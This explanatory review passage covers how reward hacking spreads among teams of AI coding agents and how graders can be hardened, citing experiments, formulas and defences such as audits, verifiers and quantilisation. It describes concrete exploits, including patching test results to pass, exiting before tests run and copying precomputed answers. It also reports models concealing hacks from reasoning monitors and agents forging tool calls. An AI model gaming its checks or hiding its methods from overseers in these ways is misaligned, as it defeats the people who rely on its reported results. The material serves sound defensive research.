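A made-up example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a training run can reinforce 10,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one environment, all 10,000 can use a trick that works only there. If they come equally from 100 environments, at most 100 can use any one such trick, but all 10,000 can still reinforce a habit of working out what the grader rewards.

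The hypothesis comes from a simple mathematical model in which even a very rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if training is varied enough. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between where the tendency dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. If the line's slope were −1, for example, a tendency ten times rarer at the start would need ten times as much variety to dominate.

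Avalon-M1's 147 environments provide the kind of varied training this hypothesis concerns, but Zarov and colleagues did not measure its grader gap, and Højmark and colleagues tested models working alone. The exploits in the audit can't settle whether the hypothesis is true either, because a model that had only learned to look through a project's later history would copy the same fixes as one that was reasoning about its grader.

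## Does gaming spread from one agent to the others?

An exploit can spread through a team without any training. Agents that work together read one another's code, notes and plans, so one agent can copy an exploit it would never have thought of itself. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with language models that write programs. The copying agents' weights stayed fixed, so the results measure imitation, not reinforcement through shared weights.

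### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered the design and predictions of each experiment. About four-fifths of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each programming problem had a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, such as by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the wrong answer the test requires. The instructions prohibited cheating and said that agents could instead write ABORT and explain why the task was impossible.

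Agents in teams could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Each submission was automatically labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Honest code always failed the faulty test, so it was labelled "rejected", while code that cheated to pass was labelled "accepted".

Agents working alone rarely cheated, but in teams told that passing work would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. In its summary of the results, *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) gives 4 per cent for agents that had seen only honest work.

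Vaid also took code from an agent that had cheated, planted it in other agents' records and changed one feature of the record at a time. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when the label was "accepted", which is good evidence that the example itself causes cheating. The gap between 94 and 4 per cent is weaker evidence because agents may cheat more on some problems than others, and the records for those problems would then contain most of the cheats.

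Agents also carried the behaviour over to new problems. In one experiment, each agent solved two problems in a single conversation and saw an empty record for the second. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70 per cent cheated on the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen nothing. The two problems had different faulty tests, so the agents could not simply reuse the code they had seen.

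The largest experiment put agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each. Some networks were grids in which each agent had six neighbours. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. At that rate, one cheater with six neighbours would produce about 2.6 more in the next round. The true number is probably lower, because some of the 44 per cent had several cheating neighbours.

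The experiment had 2,292 agents, enough for only about nine networks. Since agents in the same network influence one another, the rates are less certain than they would be with 2,292 independent agents.

### Rejections and warnings

Rejecting a cheat only partly prevented other agents from cheating. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled "rejected" in the planted record. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw a rejected cheat then cheated too.

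That is close to the 33 per cent who cheated with an empty record, so the rejected example may have added little. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because they come from experiments with different rules for acceptance. Even with the rejections, cheating was more common than among agents working alone. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. Agents did copy less when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

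A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced cheating as long as the record didn't label the cheat as accepted. Once it did, warnings largely failed. *Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos and colleagues, similarly found that ideas agents pass on by persuading one another didn't spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them.

This is a problem for any team with an automatic grader. The grader can score a program within seconds, so its acceptance will usually arrive before a teammate has had time to read the code and object.

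### Copying an exploit learned in training

Hu and colleagues started with agents that had learned to game a grader through reinforcement learning. To produce them, they trained models on invented documents describing weaknesses in a testing program, then rewarded the models for solving hard programming problems under a grader with those weaknesses. Two of these models became the sources of the exploit. One, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a file that changed failed test results to passes. The other, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the program before the tests could check anything.

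A program counted as a hack if it used a known trick to pass the leaky grader but failed a stricter one. The researchers inspected 400 such programs by hand and agreed with the classification every time.

They then showed 14 ordinary models a source's passing programs as examples of the team's earlier work. The examples solved other problems, so the models could copy the trick but not the answers. The models almost never copied the trick from sources whose training had left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning.

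The table shows results for eight of the models. The source in these tests was a Gemini-3.1-Pro agent that had picked up the trick from other agents' code. The first column gives the percentage of programs that were hacks when a model saw ten examples and had one attempt. The second covers only problems where the first attempt failed, and gives the percentage on which the model used a hack while revising its code. In the third, the model worked alongside the source for 12 rounds and could consult everyone's earlier programs and results.

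| Model | One attempt | Retries after failing | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 87.1 | 79.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.2 | 66.7 | 21.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 59.8 | 86.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 43.8 | 42.6 | 38.7 |
| Claude-Opus-5 | 24.2 | 51.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.4 | 29.0 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.2 | 38.1 | 0.0 |

Hacking rates differ greatly between models, and a model's rate also depends on the situation. GPT-5.5 almost never used a hack on its first attempt, but it used one on 29 per cent of the problems it had failed. Testing only first attempts would therefore badly underestimate the risk.

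The exploit also spread through plans written in ordinary language. When the Qwen source wrote the plans and 13 other models wrote the code, all 13 produced some hacks. With one attempt each, the hack rate ranged from 0.2 per cent for Claude-Opus-5 to 16 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. When the planner had not learned to hack, the rate was zero for every model.

### When an exploit grows and when it dies out

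Hu and colleagues also tested whether an exploit would persist after its source left. The source gave examples only to the first agent in a chain. The first agent's passing programs, with no hacks filtered out, became the examples for the second, and so on through six agents.

Let $x_t$ be the fraction of hacks among the passing programs at step $t$ of the chain, and let each agent see $k$ of those programs. Write $\theta_1$ for the probability that an agent produces a hack when exactly one of its examples is a hack, and $u_0$ for the probability that it passes when none of them is. Theorem 5.1 of the paper shows that while hacks are rare,

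$$x_{t+1} \approx \mathcal{R}\,x_t, \qquad \mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

The chance that one of the $k$ examples is a hack is about $k x_t$, and the agent then copies it with probability $\theta_1$, so hacks make up about $k\theta_1 x_t$ of its attempts. Dividing by $u_0$, the fraction of attempts that pass, gives the fraction of hacks among the programs that the next agent can see. A small fraction of hacks grows if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and shrinks if $\mathcal{R}$ is below 1.

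For example, suppose agents see 5 examples and copy a single hack 10 per cent of the time. On hard problems, where honest attempts pass 25 per cent of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 2, so the fraction of hacks initially doubles at each step. On easy problems, where 80 per cent pass, $\mathcal{R}$ is about 0.6 and the hacks die out. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but on easy problems they supply many more honest examples.

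The measurements fit this account. On problems that were hard for Gemini-3.1-Pro, the estimate of $\mathcal{R}$ was 3.40 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34), and hacks became more common along the chain. On the full set of problems, the estimate for the same model was below 1 and hacks died out. For Gemini-3.5-Flash, the estimate was below 1 and hacks died out on both sets.

The estimate of 3.40 applies only to hacked examples with comments that justified the hack. Without such comments, the estimate for the same model and problems was below 1. Another language model judged that justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chain. One plausible reason is selection, since if agents more often copy hacks that have persuasive justifications, those justifications reach more of the later agents.

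The researchers also tested whether mixing genuine solutions into what each agent passed on could curb the exploit. The formula predicted that hacks would stop spreading once genuine solutions made up about 53 per cent of the candidate programs. When no genuine solutions were mixed in, hacks grew more common. Hacks persisted when the share was 36 per cent and died out when it was 53 or 69 per cent.

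The theorem assumes that agents never hack unless they have seen a hack. This was true in these measurements but not in Vaid's teams, where a third of the agents cheated when the record was empty. In a team like that, new cheats would keep appearing even if $\mathcal{R}$ were well below 1.

### More work for the agent that cheats

Gaming can also change which agent gets the work. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, an orchestrator assigned each problem to one of four agents after seeing their earlier programs and their pass rates under the leaky grader. Several of the models tested as orchestrators chose the source more often than they chose the ordinary version of the same model, and some did so even without information about the agents' size or cost. An orchestrator can do this without cheating, just by relying on the pass rates. If the team shares its code, sending more work to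 the source also gives the other agents more hacks to copy.

In a related test, a model combined the programs of one source and three honest agents into a final version. If at least one honest program had passed the leaky grader, every model delivered a hack less than 1 per cent of the time. If none had passed, Claude-Opus-4.7 delivered a hack 43 per cent of the time with the Gemma source, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so 35 per cent of the time with the Qwen source. As in the chains, the exploit survived most often on problems that the honest agents couldn't solve.

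### What code review gains and costs

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of code review on teams with the Qwen source as planner. In the first, each agent checked its own program before submitting it. This reduced hacking in every model, but most still produced some hacks. A separate test suggests one reason. When asked about the tricks in general, a model trained to hack could still identify them as cheating. When asked about code it might write itself, it was more likely to describe the trick as a safeguard against cheating.

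A separate verifier that accepted or rejected each program blocked most hacks. Most verifiers let more hacks through when they were also told that the program had passed its tests, even though that result came from the grader the hack had exploited. When the team received the verifier's objections and tried again, every verifier reduced the number of hacks delivered, and several reduced it to zero or nearly zero. But even these verifiers rejected some genuine solutions.

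Those mistakes cost more than the lost work. If a verifier accepts a fraction $a_H$ of hacks and $a_N$ of the other passing programs, it changes the growth factor to

$$\mathcal{R}\,\frac{a_H}{a_N}$$

Suppose $\mathcal{R}$ is 3.40 and a verifier accepts 20 per cent of hacks and 90 per cent of honest programs. The factor falls to 0.76 and the exploit dies out. If the verifier still accepts 20 per cent of hacks but only 50 per cent of honest programs, the factor is 1.36 and the exploit keeps spreading, because rejecting honest programs removes examples that would have diluted the hacks. The formula assumes that the verifier's feedback doesn't change how the agents behave, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

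### Permission or method?

When a teammate's cheat is accepted, an agent sees a method it might not have thought of and a sign that cheating is permitted. Hiding the code would keep the agent from learning the method, whereas changing what the team accepts would remove the permission.

Vaid's results mostly support permission as the explanation. The cheat was simple enough for agents to invent unaided, and many did as soon as they were told passing work would be accepted. Agents copied less when told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, even though the code was still there to copy. Permission alone does not easily explain why most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected".

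Method probably matters more in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, where the tricks exploited details of a testing program. In the attempts used to estimate $\mathcal{R}$, the Gemini models never produced a hack after seeing only honest examples. But those experiments can't separate the two explanations, because agents always learned that the examples had passed the grader. The effect of the justifying comments suggests that method alone was not enough, though the programs with comments may have differed in other ways.

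Further support for permission comes from a task with an obvious method. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked twelve language models to recommend suppliers for a company. The instructions included a regulation that favoured certified suppliers for large purchases, although these suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across the same set of conditions, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. Choosing a cheaper supplier takes no skill, so an inability to break the rule can't explain these differences.

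Small cues made a large difference to some models. Gemini 3 Flash always complied when told only that the rule required certified suppliers, but complied just 34 per cent of the time when also told that violators faced a small chance of a $2,400 fine. GPT-OSS-120B always complied in both cases. News of what had happened to another agent, such as escaping an audit, also caused large compliance failures across the twelve models. In 96 per cent of violations, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning, so it had not overlooked it.

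A model that rarely copies a technical exploit may lack the skill rather than the willingness. After seeing ten programs by the Qwen source, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used a hack on only about 1 per cent of the problems it had failed at first. When the same source wrote plans for it and revised them after each failure, the model used a hack on 37 per cent of all problems. It was willing to follow the plans but seems not to have learned the trick from examples. A more capable model that was equally willing might have copied it.

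Mawer, a software developer, had two Anthropic models work on a small program with a test that they could pass honestly only by breaking other tests. In some runs, the program already contained a similar cheat, with a comment saying that a colleague had approved it. The models didn't cheat in any of the 200 runs, although writing in the expected answer would have been easy. They also left the old cheat in place in all 80 runs that contained it, so the next agent could find it. This was one person's experiment on a toy project, and it mainly shows that a high rate of copying isn't inevitable.

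Differences in design also explain part of the gap between 94 per cent in Vaid's study and 1.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 in the study by Hu and colleagues. Vaid's agents could get their work accepted only by cheating, whereas the agents in the other study could pass by solving the problem. However, Vaid's agents cheated despite being explicitly told not to, while the copying agents in the other study were given no such instruction.

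### Copying without a common reward

The copying agents in both studies received no reward and learned nothing permanent. They were imitating a teammate, so the experiments can't show what happens when a whole team trains on a shared reward. Agents without a common reward may also do more than imitate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately pooled their efforts in July 2026 to satisfy a grader.

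Imitation and training could reinforce each other. If one agent in a team of ten finds an exploit and each of the others copies it 94 per cent of the time, the training data would contain about 9.5 successful uses of it instead of one. Lyu and colleagues found that a single model learned an exploit sooner when it produced more rewarded examples at the start, so a team whose members copy one another would probably learn the exploit sooner than one whose members never see one another's work. Neither contagion study tested this, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat that gets into a training set causes lasting misbehaviour.

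## Can the measurement be made harder to exploit?

Designers can make the measurement harder to exploit, often with little effort, at least against exploits that agents already use. They can hide answers, adjust the scoring rule to account for guessing, or inspect a sample of the work. But agents can learn during training to satisfy any check that affects the reward, and agents that share a reward also share what they learn about the check.

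### Tactics from human organisations

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) lists ways to stop people from gaming a measure. Designers can keep the measure secret, randomise part of it, combine several measures, or settle some details only after the work is done. Manheim was thinking mainly of employees, schools and regulators.

People who don't know how their work will be measured can only pursue what they think the goal is. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people receive rewards and infer what earned them, so a secret measure works best once, like a set of exam questions. Secrecy helps even less in reinforcement learning, because training reinforces whatever scored well, even if the agent hasn't worked out the rule.

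A team of agents can also discover what a secret test checks faster than a single agent can. Suppose a grader always inspects the same one of 64 files. An agent that spoils one file per attempt and watches for a drop in its score needs about 32 attempts on average to find the inspected file. Eight agents that share their results need four or five rounds on average. Secrecy still protects a test that designers use only to monitor the agents, provided its results never affect training.

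If designers draw the weights on several measures afresh each time, the average reward is the same as with fixed weights at their average values. The uncertainty might deter a risk-averse employee, but a learner that maximises average reward will still use any exploit that raises that average. Random inspection is more promising, because agents can't predict a fresh draw, however much information they share.

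Even so, random inspection can fail under GRPO, a common training method that divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose honest attempts earn 2 and a trick earns 10. If designers inspect 10 per cent of attempts and give a caught trick −70, the trick earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 70 = 2 on average, so any harsher penalty should deter it. But in a GRPO group of 16 attempts, 8 of them using the trick, inspectors have a 43 per cent chance of checking none of the 8, and each of those then gets an advantage of +1. If they catch one, dividing by the spread reduces even an enormous penalty to an advantage of about −3.9. On average, the trick keeps an advantage of at least +0.26, however large the penalty. Inspecting 25 per cent of attempts, with a large penalty, would make its average advantage negative.

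Combining measures helps most when their incentives conflict. Manheim argues that even crude measures of neglected goals are worth adding. For example, counting the hours pupils spend in art classes would reduce the pressure on schools to cut those classes. But combining measures also makes it harder for designers to see how people might game them.

If the reward adds up several measures, a team can raise whichever is easiest to fake. Designers can make this harder by requiring work to pass every check, so that a trick has to fool all of them at once. If a trick fools each of three independent checks 10 per cent of the time, it fools all three once in 1,000 attempts on average. A team can weaken this protection if different agents learn to fool different checks.

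Finally, designers can look at finished work before deciding which measures to count. Manheim's main objections are that people find this unfair and that it delays feedback. Unfairness matters less for AI agents, and training already waits for a batch of attempts to finish. Many of the repairs to Avalon-M1's environments came from inspecting behaviour in this way. Of the four tactics, this one and random inspection seem to hold up best against information-sharing, but both require somebody to keep looking, because agents can exploit a fixed model that judges every batch by the same standards, as they can any other grader.

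### Correcting for guesses

Some exploits need no access to the grader, only a lopsided test, like the one on which Avalon-M1's graphics drivers did well by rejecting every shader. Suppose 93 of 100 test items should fail and 7 should pass, so a program that always answers "fail" has an accuracy of 0.93. An honest but unfinished program that recognises 60 per cent of the passing items and 80 per cent of the failing ones has an accuracy of only

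$$0.07 \times 0.6 + 0.93 \times 0.8 = 0.786$$

Raw accuracy therefore ranks the honest program below the useless one. Avalon-M1's designers adopted a standard statistic called Youden's J, $J = a + b - 1$, which reverses the order. The honest program scores 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4, and the useless one, which always gives the same answer, scores 0.

With the correction, each passing item adds 1/7 to J and each failing item only 1/93, so luck on the seven passing items can change the score a lot. A single coin-tossing program averages 0, but the best of 16 would score about 0.35, close to the honest program's 0.4. More passing items would reduce this noise. Youden's J also doesn't protect against a leaked answer key, since a program that used one would get a perfect score of 1.

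### Hardening the environment

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how much ordinary precautions help. The benchmark gives language models tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task has an honest solution, but most environments of this kind also offer shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. Instead, it used two calls to list the files, find one that held the grader's precomputed identifiers and copy them.

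Thaman tested 13 models, each working alone, with and without four precautions.

| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| No precautions | 6.5% |
| Randomised file names or codes | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Access only to the files a task needs | 4.1% |
| Protected grader with strict rules on format | 3.8% |
| All four precautions | 0.8% |

The share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2 per cent without the precautions to 82.8 per cent with all four. Once Thaman removed the folder with the identifiers, o3 solved the log task legitimately. This is good evidence that many exploits persist only because nobody has taken simple steps to prevent them.

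Low exploit rates on easy tasks may not hold on harder ones, however. Thaman also made the tasks harder without adding shortcuts, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model exploited the harder tasks at least as often as the easier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent and o3's from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent.

The models also did not train in the hardened environments, so the test measures their existing behaviour rather than what they would learn there. Agents in Avalon-M1 often looked for another route to an answer when researchers blocked one. At an exploit rate of 0.8 per cent, a training step with 256 attempts would still include about two exploits, and training would reinforce any that the grader rewarded.

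### Errors that training records can't reveal

Designers can't tell from a rising score alone whether a grader still accepts bad work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a program checks the answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 while $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The score, $p$, goes up by half, but the share of correct answers falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

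Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably detect such errors from the training record alone. For example, a checker might accept two answers, A and B. In one possible world both are correct, and in another B is wrong. The checker gives the same scores in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record, however much detail is recorded from that checker. A method that used only this record to suppress B when it was wrong would also suppress it when it was correct.

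The theorem assumes that nobody knows anything about the task except the checker's verdicts, but people usually know more. An engineer can tell that a graphics driver is useless if it rejects every program, even if its score is high. The theorem still explains why a rising score and a complete set of logs can't replace such knowledge.

Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter language model to replace digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying the hint always passed. After ordinary training on new problems, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

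They then added audits, which reveal whether an accepted answer is really correct. They used the audits in training to make the wrong answers less likely, with a method designed not to slow the rise in accepted answers. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent of answers were correct. Auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers gave almost the same result, 95.2 per cent.

Partial auditing worked so well in part because the model had one obvious trick, and auditing some uses of it taught the model to avoid it in unaudited cases too. A large team of agents with many rare tricks would probably need more audits. The auditors in the experiment also made no mistakes.

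### When reward models make the same mistake

Audits are expensive, so designers might look for a cheaper warning sign. One candidate is disagreement among several estimates of the reward. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, has an agent choose actions by the score

$$\frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\mu$ is an action's average estimated value, $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among the agent's own value estimates, and $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among simulated human annotators. The other three symbols set how heavily disagreement counts. If all three are 1, an action with $\mu = 8$ and a total disagreement of 3 scores 8/(1 + 3) = 2. An action with $\mu = 5$ and a total disagreement of 0.25 scores 5/(1 + 0.25) = 4, so the agent prefers the second.

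Singha tested this in a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three traps that also gave a reward. Over the final 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps about 4,290 times and the cautious agent 274 times, which is 93.6 per cent fewer. In another comparison on a grid of the same size, the standard agent made 141 visits and the cautious agent 10, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

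The cautious agent's average reward was 1.23, compared with 165.87 for the standard agent. Most of that drop was intended, because the standard agent collected its reward from traps. But 1.23 is far below the reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which suggests that the cautious agent often avoided the traps without doing the task.

The method assumes that estimates disagree more where the reward is more wrong. This assumption may fail for an ensemble, which combines several reward models, because the models often learn from the same human comparisons and start from the same language model. If the people who made the comparisons tended to prefer long answers, every reward model can learn to overrate length. They will then all give a long, empty answer a high score, with little disagreement.

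A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose each model's error has variance 1, and a fraction $\rho$ of that variance comes from an error that all the models share. The variance of the average error of $K$ models is

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, averaging five models reduces the variance of the error from 1 to 0.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to about 0.5. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that differs between models, so it gives no warning when an optimiser exploits the shared part. Taking the lowest score instead of the average helps only if at least one model gives the exploit a low score. Moya and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

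Models trained by different people on different data would share fewer errors. A team gains little from having five copies of one model vote on whether work is acceptable, because the copies tend to make the same errors.

### The stated reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a different kind of caution, inverse reward design, in 2017. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence about what they wanted, given the situations they had in mind, whereas agents normally treat the reward as the goal itself. For example, designers write a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, but forget about lava because there was none where they tested the robot. When the robot meets lava, it infers that the reward provides no information about lava, and goes around.

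The method needs a model of how designers choose rewards. It assumes that they are more likely to write a reward $\tilde{r}$ if it would lead to good behaviour in the setting they had in mind:

$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, V^*(\tilde{r})\right)$$

$V^*(\tilde{r})$ is the true value, under the goal $r^*$, of the behaviour that $\tilde{r}$ would produce there. A larger $\beta$ (not Singha's $\beta$) means more careful designers. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which goals are likely given the reward it received.

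The litter game shows that the method needs more than the written reward to tell some goals apart. The robots' reward counts the pieces they collect, and the designers' goal might be either that number or that number minus the pieces dropped. If the designers were imagining robots that couldn't drop litter, they would have written the same reward for either goal, so the reward doesn't change how likely each goal is.

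Now the robots can also drop litter. Honest work is worth 4 under either goal. Dropping litter and collecting it again is worth 10 under one goal and 0 under the other, an average of 5. Robots that maximise the average would therefore still drop litter. They work honestly only if they also avoid actions that might be worthless.

The robots also need to know which setting the designers had in mind. If they wrongly believed that the designers had considered dropping, they would reason that anyone who objected to it would probably have written a different reward. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a choice between two rewards, one for each goal, the robots would be 89 per cent confident under the formula that dropping doesn't matter. And if the true goal isn't on the robots' list of possible goals, being cautious about the listed goals may not protect it.

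These requirements are manageable in a small simulated world but much harder to meet for language models, whose designers can't list all the situations they had in mind. A team might need only some cautious members, though, since the litter exploit fails if either robot refuses to do its part.

### When a check becomes a target

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of gaming. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned a shortcut. Google concluded that developers should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

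In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

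If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, every 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Hacks that the reasoning did not mention would have risen roughly fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from 888 to about 801. Anyone counting hacks from the reasoning would have seen a 10 per cent decline.

This was one small run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

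A similar problem could be worse when the reviewer is on the same team. In Google's run, only the inspected model had an incentive to change. A reviewer that shares the team's reward also loses reward when it reports a trick, so training can teach the workers to hide their tricks and the reviewer not to report them. Code review can reduce gaming when the reviewer's weights are fixed, but experiments with fixed reviewers don't test whether training on a shared reward would teach the reviewer to stop reporting tricks.

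### Rewarding evidence

One option is to reward reviewers separately for following a procedure that something outside the team can verify. Luo and colleagues tried this on the pair of agents that had learned to approve each other's work without its log. Their method, PROVE, changes only the reward used in training. The game's points stay the same, so agents are still told they were wrong when they reject correct work.

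| Situation | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better than accepting, however likely the work is to be correct. An ordinary penalty for approving bad work doesn't have this property. Suppose a reviewer without a log gets +1 for a verdict that turns out right and −1 for one that turns out wrong, plus an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting wrong work. If the work is correct with probability $\pi$, accepting without looking pays unless

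$$\lambda > \frac{4\pi - 2}{1-\pi}$$

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when 87 per cent of the work is correct, and 196 when 99 per cent is correct, so designers would have to keep raising it as the agents improved.

Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 192 interactions of six episodes each. In tests of ten episodes on new tasks, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0 to 1.0 per cent. The agents succeeded at their own tasks 86.5 per cent of the time, compared with 87.0 per cent before training. They still accepted about as often as before when they received the complete log, so they had not simply learned to reject everything.

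The improvement didn't require training both agents. A trained reviewer paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts, compared with 72.5 per cent for an untrained reviewer. But the agents did need a separate reward for their own tasks. After four training updates without that reward, task success was 80.8 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the full method, because reviewing and working use the same weights.

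In the game, both agents receive the sum of the points for their two verdicts. PROVE avoids the trouble this shared reward causes in training by rewarding each verdict separately. It also relies on a check that agents can't influence, a program that compares the messages with the original log. Even this simple check made mistakes. In games where messages could carry the whole log, over a third of the trained model's approvals that the program classed as unsupported had followed a complete log in a format it didn't recognise.

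The method also requires knowing during training whether the reviewed work is correct. If that information came from a grader that accepts stored answers or copied fixes, a reviewer would earn +1 for reading the full log and approving work that used either trick. Luo and colleagues add that the method does not cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess. For use outside the laboratory, they recommend signed tool outputs or logs that agents can add to but not alter, because the agents in the OpenAI incident of July 2026 forged tool calls in their own transcripts.

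## Does it help to optimise the measure less hard?

Designers can also keep a flawed measure and limit how hard agents optimise it. A proxy reward often tracks the true goal at first and diverges from it only later, so a team that stops short of the maximum may keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm. Several such methods have proven guarantees, but only for a single decision-maker. If each agent in a team has its own limit, the team as a whole can still optimise the measure very hard.

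### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to end training before the true reward starts to fall. The difficulty is knowing when, because designers usually can't observe the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from their geometric account, in which each reward function is a direction. Designers first assume that the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's is at most $\theta$. They then stop as soon as

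$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the rate at which the proxy rises when nothing constrains the policy.

In the earlier cleaning-robot example, the proxy was $3x + 2y$ and the true value $x + 2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are hours spent on floors and kitchens. These directions are about 30 degrees apart, and $\lVert R \rVert$ is 3.6, so the threshold is 1.8. The proxy rises by 3.6 per unit of distance while the robots have spare time, but by only 0.7 once they are using all 10 hours. The rule therefore ends training at that point, with a true value of 14.2 instead of the 10 that full optimisation would give.

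If the assumed angle is large enough, the true reward never falls during training. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented any fall in every case, but stopping early also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it stops training when any reward function within the assumed angle could begin to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

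Assuming an angle that is too large or too small can lower the true reward. If the robots' true value were $2.1x + 2y$ and designers assumed 30 degrees, training would stop at a true value of 20.6 when it could have reached 21. If the true value were $x + 2y$ and they assumed only 10 degrees, the rule would never stop training and the robots would end at 10. Designers can estimate the angle by having experts judge the true reward for a sample of behaviour.

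The rule is harder to apply to a team. Applying it requires knowing how often the agents take each action in each situation, and ten agents with five possible actions each have nearly 10 million combinations of actions. Even for small single-agent problems, Karwowski and colleagues had to approximate the path that training takes.

### Choosing at random from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how hard an agent optimises in each decision instead of how long it trains. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her method, quantilisation. A quantiliser starts from a base policy, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected proxy reward and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it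 becomes an ordinary maximiser.

The method limits harm even when nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let $p(a)$ be the probability that the base policy takes action $a$, and let $c(a)$ be the harm it does, which is never negative. The quantiliser discards all but a fraction $q$ of the base policy's choices and scales up the rest, so it takes any action with probability at most $p(a)/q$. Its expected harm is therefore at most

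$$\sum_a \frac{p(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q} \times (\text{expected harm of the base policy})$$

If the base policy causes a disaster once in 10,000 days, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ causes one at most once in 1,000 days. Taylor proved that quantilisation is optimal among methods that limit harm in this way. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to taking an apple from a large heap in which one is rotten. An apple picked at random is almost certainly safe, but searching for the highest-scoring apple might lead to the rotten one.

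*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model, such as a language model, as one natural way to build a quantiliser. Picking the best of ten samples from the base policy gives the same limit as $q = 0.1$, because an action can be picked only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times $p(a)$.

### Five agents that each choose separately

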